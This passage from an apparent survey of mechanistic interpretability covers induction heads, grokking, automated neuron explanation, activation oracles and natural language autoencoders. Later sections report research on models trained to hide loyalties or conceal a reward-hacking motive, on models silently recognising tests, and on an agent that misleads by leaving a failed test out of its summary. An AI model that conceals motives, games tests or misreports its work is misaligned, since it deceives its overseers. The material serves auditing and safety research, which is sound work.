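| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
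| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came partly from ablation. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the team removed the induction heads. But as Barez and colleagues note, ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that the ability developed because the head formed. A second experiment addressed this by changing the architecture. Each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

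$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With mixed keys, an induction head needs only one layer, and one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier than usual.

The evidence for large models seems weaker than "medium". The team had no ablations for them and only about 15 checkpoints per model, saved at every doubling of training steps. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so anything that formed during it would have seemed to form at the same time. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

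The claim also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that the heads that infer a task from a few examples are a different set, called function vector heads.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) froze selected activations during training to study how induction heads form. Many of these heads arise in parallel and their effects add up, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). If researchers remove the strongest, weaker ones compensate with almost no loss of accuracy.

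### Grokking in modular addition

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but learns to handle new examples only much later, often abruptly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained one case by first working out the network's algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to do well on the rest.

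The finished network uses the rotation method that Chughtai and colleagues extended to other groups. It mainly uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and for each one a number $a$ becomes an angle of $360ak/113$ degrees. To add 50 and 80, whose sum is 17 on this clock, the network does the following at frequency 14:

1. The embedding represents 50 by the cosine and sine of 70.1°, which are 0.341 and 0.940, and 80 by those of 328.1°, which are 0.849 and −0.528.
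2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine of the summed angle, $0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) = 0.786$, and in a similar way its sine, 0.619. These belong to 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17.
3. The output weights score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one.

One frequency is not enough to choose the answer reliably, because some wrong answers have almost the same angle as the right one. The table gives the scores of three candidates.

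| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total, weighted equally | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

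Nanda and colleagues then tracked two *progress measures* over training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, which shows how well the rotation algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the logits, which shows how well the network can do by memorisation.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
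|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network built the rotation algorithm gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance then improved suddenly when the network shed the memorised answers. The likely cause is *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The rotation algorithm gets the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it over memorisation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never grokked.

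No one could have used these measures for advance warning, since the team needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also said they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Even closely related tasks may need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracked progress well in modular addition and another in modular multiplication.

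Language models may not go through the same three phases. Grokking depended on showing the network a small dataset thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues used enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, although both still improved sharply. The models in the induction study never saw the same text twice, so they had much less opportunity to memorise first and clean up later. The more general lesson, that a mechanism can develop well before behaviour changes, doesn't depend on repeated data.

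### Circuits and scaling laws

The average loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters and data, a pattern known as a *scaling law*. In 2022, Conjecture reported Olah's suggestion that even a smooth learning curve may consist of many small bumps, each from a circuit forming. Olah developed the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, speculating that some circuits may have to form before others can. He also speculated that a map of these dependencies, showing how much capacity each circuit takes up and how much it lowers the loss, might explain both the course of training and the scaling laws.

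Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into mathematics. They assumed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. Training learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the $k$-th most common is useful on a fraction of the data proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the loss still to be removed after $n$ quanta is proportional to

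$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and loss follows a scaling law with exponent $\alpha$. The measured exponent in six Pythia models was 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5.6%, and halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many parameters.

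The quantization model worked well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The model fit language less well, since the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most tokens depend on several quanta, but accepted that learning might instead be gradual.

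"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the weights of a small Pythia model, in the hope that each group would correspond to a quantum, the theory's term for a discrete skill that a model learns. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would follow a power law with exponent $-(1+\alpha)$, or about −1.08 for these models. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, since any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44 would have agreed too.

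Later work supports parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, and which seems to fit published scaling laws better.

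The most direct test of Olah's suggestion is Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra's *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2026). The method splits the change in loss on each token into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights, then groups tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. In a small transformer that added three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that required carrying a one. In the best group found this way, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% for the new method. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found sudden improvements in skills such as placing a comma after a parenthetical phrase, even though the overall loss on those tokens fell smoothly.

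This is good evidence that smooth curves can hide sudden changes. It doesn't show that all learning works this way, and Kangaslahti and colleagues did not trace a circuit for each change. Both of their models had only three layers.

### Developmental interpretability

Progress measures require researchers to know the mechanism beforehand. *Developmental interpretability*, an agenda that the non-profit Timaeus took up in 2023, aims to detect new structure as it forms during training, without this knowledge. Its main tool is the *local learning coefficient*, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Roughly, it measures how complex a network's current solution is by how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

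Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so making the tolerance $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight can vary freely, and the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The same change in tolerance makes the strip only ten times narrower. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so the strip is the simpler solution even though both networks have two weights. For a real network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling weights near the current ones.

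The theory predicts which solution a learner should prefer after $n$ examples. It is the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the solution's loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while a complex one has 0.09 and 20. The simple one wins until about 14,000 examples, after which the complex one's lower loss outweighs its complexity. A smooth increase in data can thus cause an abrupt change of solution.

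*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) confirmed predictions of this kind in the network that stores features as the corners of polygons. During training, the network can move from a four-sided arrangement to a pentagon, which lowers its loss but raises its coefficient. The formula describes a Bayesian learner that weighs all possible parameter settings at once, but ordinary training follows a single path through them.

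Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to an attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, and then began to form previous token heads, followed by induction heads. This order makes sense because the induction circuit depends on previous token heads. Nobody has determined what mainly changes in the fifth stage. Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to decide when to look for new structure, but they need other methods to find out what formed.

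### Checkpoints of language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies agree that models learn simple statistics first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models' predictions initially follow the frequency of single words and later the frequency of longer sequences. At the peak of the first phase, such simple statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions.

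Experiments on artificial data help explain the order in which mechanisms form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers first learned to predict from how often single symbols appeared in the prompt, then switched rapidly to using pairs. Evidence suggested that the simpler solution delayed the better one. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used artificial sentences with a hierarchical structure. Only the first layers were active while the model relied on neighbouring words, and the middle layers later developed representations of the deeper structure.

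Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when induction heads form from two training settings. The number of tokens needed is approximately

$$N = 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each training batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it should take about 820 million tokens but far fewer updates to the weights, about 390 instead of 2,800. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The window that Olsson and colleagues reported therefore partly reflects how they trained their models.

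The data also affect whether the heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages with repeated word pairs but kept the batch and sequence sizes the same, the heads became weaker, and at the lowest level of repetition they didn't form. This is stronger evidence about why the heads form than timing alone, because the team changed the proposed cause directly.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training. *Attention sinks*, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token whatever it is, became widespread later. In OLMo 1B, their share jumped from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, long after the induction heads had formed, so a single early transition can't account for both.

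Xu dated the formation of OLMo's induction circuit to 23 billion tokens into training, but Aoyama and colleagues thought that the heads had probably formed before 4 billion. Xu counted a head only if its attention to the right token was more than 50 times its attention elsewhere, so the two estimates may refer to different points in the same gradual strengthening. Such dates are hard to compare unless researchers use the same threshold.

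The circuit also kept changing after it formed. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. Some of the early heads turned into attention sinks, and removing them no longer affected the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. The model still needed those heads for induction, although Xu's test no longer classified them as induction heads.

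## Automated interpretation: using language models to explain internals

GPT-2 XL, a small model by 2023 standards, has 307,200 MLP neurons. At ten minutes each, describing them all would take one researcher about 25 years of full-time work. Sparse autoencoders made the problem worse, since the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features.

Researchers can automate three parts of interpretation: labelling each component, running experiments on it, and judging whether the explanation is right. Conmy and colleagues' circuit search automated some experiments without using a language model to run them, while Goodfire's agents and judge models did all three parts in 2026. The first large project, in May 2023, automated the labelling and judging.

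### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, described their method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, it works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and record the neuron's activations.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 passages that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
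3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If $s_t$ is the simulated activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars denote averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

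The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of GPT-4's explanations: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". The table applies this explanation to two invented neurons and a six-token sentence.

| Token | Simulated | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| about | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Batman | 9 | 10 | 5 |
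| opened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Every numeric column has an average of 3. For neuron 1, the score is $108 / \sqrt{108 \times 110}$, or 0.99. Neuron 2 also fires on days of the week, so its score is only $27 / \sqrt{108 \times 68}$, or 0.32, although the explanation is right about films.

Most explanations scored low. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and a later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. More capable explainers did better, but even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

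### Mixed neurons and mixed labels

GPT-4 could raise neuron 2's score by writing "films and days of the week", which would be accurate. But a label for a neuron with ten unrelated meanings would have to list all ten, and the 20 passages that activate it most strongly might show only one of them.

Bills and colleagues responded by looking for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. But the procedure adjusts each direction to increase the same score used to evaluate it, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions.

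Researchers can also apply the method to sparse autoencoder features. EleutherAI estimated that its version could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Knowing whether the labels are right is now a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Good scores and wrong explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Of the words that fitted an explanation, the share that activated the neuron (*precision*) was 0.64. Of the words that activated the neuron, the share that fitted the explanation (*recall*) was 0.50. One neuron supposedly responded to days of the week, but it didn't fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

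An explanation can score well and still fail this test because OpenAI scored each one on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about one of the two years it names. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

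Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as GPT-4's explanations implied. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt with "2000" instead of "2023" should change the answer to "2001". The tests covered numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though numbers were a partial exception. Neurons chosen because their real activations tracked the concept had much more effect.

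OpenAI had acknowledged that its explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might help count sentences or signal that the next word needs a capital letter. The causal test therefore measures more than OpenAI claimed its explanations captured. But the comparison shows that better neurons to edit existed, so anyone who used the explanations to choose them would have done little better than by guessing.

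Some explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a programming language instead. This would make them more precise but harder to read, and many of the concepts in a language model may have no short definition in code.

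Another option is to let the explainer run experiments. It could then catch the mistake about "2001" by testing a sentence that contains "2001". Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for image models that generates and edits pictures, checks how a neuron responds, and plans its next experiment from the result. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

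### Trusting an AI to audit another

OpenAI hoped that automated interpretability would improve along with AI itself. Two weeks after its work appeared, Olah agreed that this might be the only way to keep up, but gave two reasons to prefer analysis by people. One was a partly aesthetic preference for work that people can understand. Nobody can follow the whole computer proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The more serious reason was that people would have to trust the AI doing the auditing. Ways around this might make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, and it is valuable partly because it fails in different ones. Olah's compromise was for AI to speed up the research while people checked the important parts.

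Scoring offers some protection against false labels, because they would usually get low scores. It offers much less protection against omissions. If a neuron had a dangerous function that appeared in one passage in a million, an explainer could leave that function out of the label and its score would barely drop.

The concern has become more pressing as explainers have become more like the models they explain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models needed only a little fine-tuning to describe their own features faithfully, and that explanations were better when the explainer more closely resembled its target. Later methods use a copy of the target model as the starting point for the explainer.

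### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations into the oracle's own residual stream at placeholder tokens. If $h_i$ is the oracle's stream at a placeholder and $v_i$ is the activation from the target, the new value is

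$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This rescales $v_i$ to the norm of $h_i$, so the oracle can take activations of any norm as input. A plain-language question follows, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The team trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three, even counting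 methods that only prompt the target model.

An oracle might reconstruct the target model's prompt from the activations and answer from that, revealing nothing beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues had partly controlled for it by training models on facts about invented people and then prompting them with only a name. The oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% without oracle training, so they can read some information from activations that isn't in the prompt, though not reliably.

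Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports tests in which they were right on 17% to 65% of samples. For free-text answers, the best predictor of correctness was how often the oracle gave the same answer over twenty attempts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether such tools help an AI agent audit a model. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. On the models easiest to audit, adding an activation oracle improved results for 8 of the 14 behaviours. On one of these models, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1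 of 16 without.

But on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, tools that read or changed activations made the agent perform slightly worse on average. The best tool overall had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue. It used no activations and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Agents also sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis from useful evidence.

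### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and the question itself may suggest an answer. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the list of features. The team measured its success by the share of variance explained:

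$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. They first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text behind each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to accurate reconstructions, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

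This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The two copies could also have developed a private code, so to check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

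The team used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. These examples are stronger evidence than the explanations alone, because the researchers could check them directly.

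The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. The vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, as the user had asked, although neither edited word was part of the answer.

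The explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates rose when the team steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, partly because the team examined only 50 tokens of each response.

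### The audit of a deliberately misaligned model

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind all these behaviors.

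Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had helped in an earlier audit of this model, but only when their training data included the documents about the study. The NLA's training data did not include those documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about the study.

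The improvement is large, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the team read the activations from. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the fake study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

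This test also bears on Olah's objection, because the verbalizer started as a copy of a model trained to conceal its motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be honest even when its target isn't, since leaving out information makes reconstruction worse. The audit is some evidence for this. But a small omission may barely affect reconstruction, and the team had trained the target to hide its motive in conversation, not from a tool that reads activations.

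### Invented details

NLA explanations often include details that aren't in the text. The explanation of the rabbit couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, an NLA might correctly identify the dynasty but name a king the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

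Reconstruction is also a poor check on an explanation's accuracy. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replaced one claim in each explanation with a false one. A surrogate model picked the right activation out of 40 for 94.9% of the altered explanations and 95.0% of the originals. This supports the argument in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

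Studies disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. They limited the increase by training explanations to distinguish between distributions of possible activations instead of reconstructing a single one.

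In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims in explanations and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Doing it only briefly at the end made the claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness. But the judge could score only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the reward did not directly improve claims about the reasoning of the model being explained.

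Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal things that a model can't report. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. They also cite a study in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. To check whether an NLA has added anything, an auditor should therefore also give the transcript to the most capable model available.

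## Reliability, auditing and safety: what the research was meant to achieve

Many of the people who took up interpretability around 2023 hoped it would make AI safer, but they had different uses in mind. In 2022 Nanda posted a list of about twenty, including auditing models before release, forecasting sudden new abilities and helping regulators. The table lists five common uses, roughly in order of how much of the model a researcher has to understand.

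| Use | What a researcher has to know |
|---|---|
| Flagging abnormal processing | What activations usually look like, but not what they mean |
| Debugging | Enough about one fault to suggest a repair |
| Detecting deception | A signal that tracks deception, including in new situations |
| Predicting failures | How a mechanism works and where it stops working |
| Guaranteeing good behaviour | Everything in the model that could affect the behaviour, on every possible input |

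Debugging can tolerate a lot of error in an explanation of the model's behavior because the researcher can test the repair. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that faulty training data made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, they could check the data. Predicting a failure requires a better understanding of the mechanism. Researchers studying indirect object identification predicted GPT-2's mistakes with repeated names because they knew the circuit worked by detecting repetition.

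A probe may be able to detect deception even if nobody understands how the model produces the signal. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* doesn't count a probe used only for detection as interpretability. But a researcher who doesn't know what a probe responds to can't predict where it will fail, and deception probes with near-perfect scores have failed on new material.

Flagging abnormal processing requires the least knowledge of what activations mean. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, proposed an ambitious version in 2022. In its example, a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with the camera, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and a detector that compared reasons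 would flag the prediction.

A much cruder detector measures how far an activation $h$ lies from those recorded on trusted inputs:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, because the two activations usually rise and fall together. The detector flags the second pair without any information about what either number represents. It would also flag many harmless inputs that differ from the trusted data, such as text in an unfamiliar language, and it would miss deception by a model that had behaved deceptively throughout the trusted data.

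### Enumerative safety

Guarantees were the most ambitious hope. In May 2023 Olah wrote that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals in averages over a set of inputs. The difference is between

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{harm}(x)\right] \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{harm}(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every possible } x$$

where $D$ is the distribution of test inputs and $\mathrm{harm}(x)$ is 1 if the model behaves harmfully on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Testing supports only the first kind of claim. If a million random test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate is probably below three in a million. At a billion prompts a day, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers daily, and the estimate holds only for prompts like the ones in the test.

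Nobody can test every input, but a network might have a finite list of features that someone could go through. This idea became known as *enumerative safety*. It has three premises:

1. Researchers can list all of a model's features.
2. They can search the list for anything that would contribute to the harmful behaviour.
3. If the search finds nothing, the model won't behave that way on any input.

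In a network without superposition, the list of features would simply be the list of neurons. This is why Anthropic treated superposition as a safety problem as well as a scientific one. It considered training models without superposition, extracting the features after training, and combining the two approaches.

Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to extract features, and they have left part of every model unexplained. Rare features are especially hard to find. A feature active on one token in a billion will appear about eight times in a training set of 8 billion activation vectors. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and others at Google DeepMind point out that larger dictionaries also keep revealing concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much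 of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Cammarata's work on neurons makes the first premise more plausible than it seemed in 2025, since a network's neurons are easy to list. But as Hindustan Times notes, it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most advanced models. A guarantee also needs a complete account of what each neuron does. In a July 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the remaining 10%, or in the last 1%.

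The second premise is hard to satisfy. Any model that can follow a spy novel has to represent deception, so finding a feature for deception proves very little. Anthropic's researchers recognised this and suggested trying to show instead that deception features never take part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells a user. That requires knowing how features connect on every prompt. But attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time, and interference weights make it difficult to read the connections from the model's weights.

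The search would also be enormous, since the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which form about 580 trillion pairs. Olah hoped that features would turn out to be organised, much as a large database is understandable because it has a structure. Image classifiers have families of features that differ in one respect, such as the angle of a curve, and the weights between them follow the same pattern. Some language model neurons seemed to detect a particular token in a particular language, so they would form a family that varies by both token and language. In image classifiers built with separate branches, similar neurons also tend to form in the same branch.

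If most features belonged to families like these, a researcher could check a whole family at once. However, most of Olah's examples came from image models, and the sorting into branches broke down in later layers. The features that matter for safety might also be the exceptions to a family's pattern.

The problem with the third premise is the most serious, because better feature extraction wouldn't solve it. Researchers name features based on the inputs they have seen, and a model may use the same feature differently on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also do harm without having any feature that represents the harm. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that deception can arise from a series of individually harmless thoughts. For example, a coding agent might choose the most favourable measure, leave a failed test out of its summary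 for brevity and describe the rest accurately. This would mislead the user, but no single step need involve a representation of lying.

Modern models also reason over thousands of tokens, and each new token depends on text the model has already written. A claim about behaviour therefore has to cover the whole sequence, including any tools the model uses, whereas a list of features describes only what can happen while the model computes one token.

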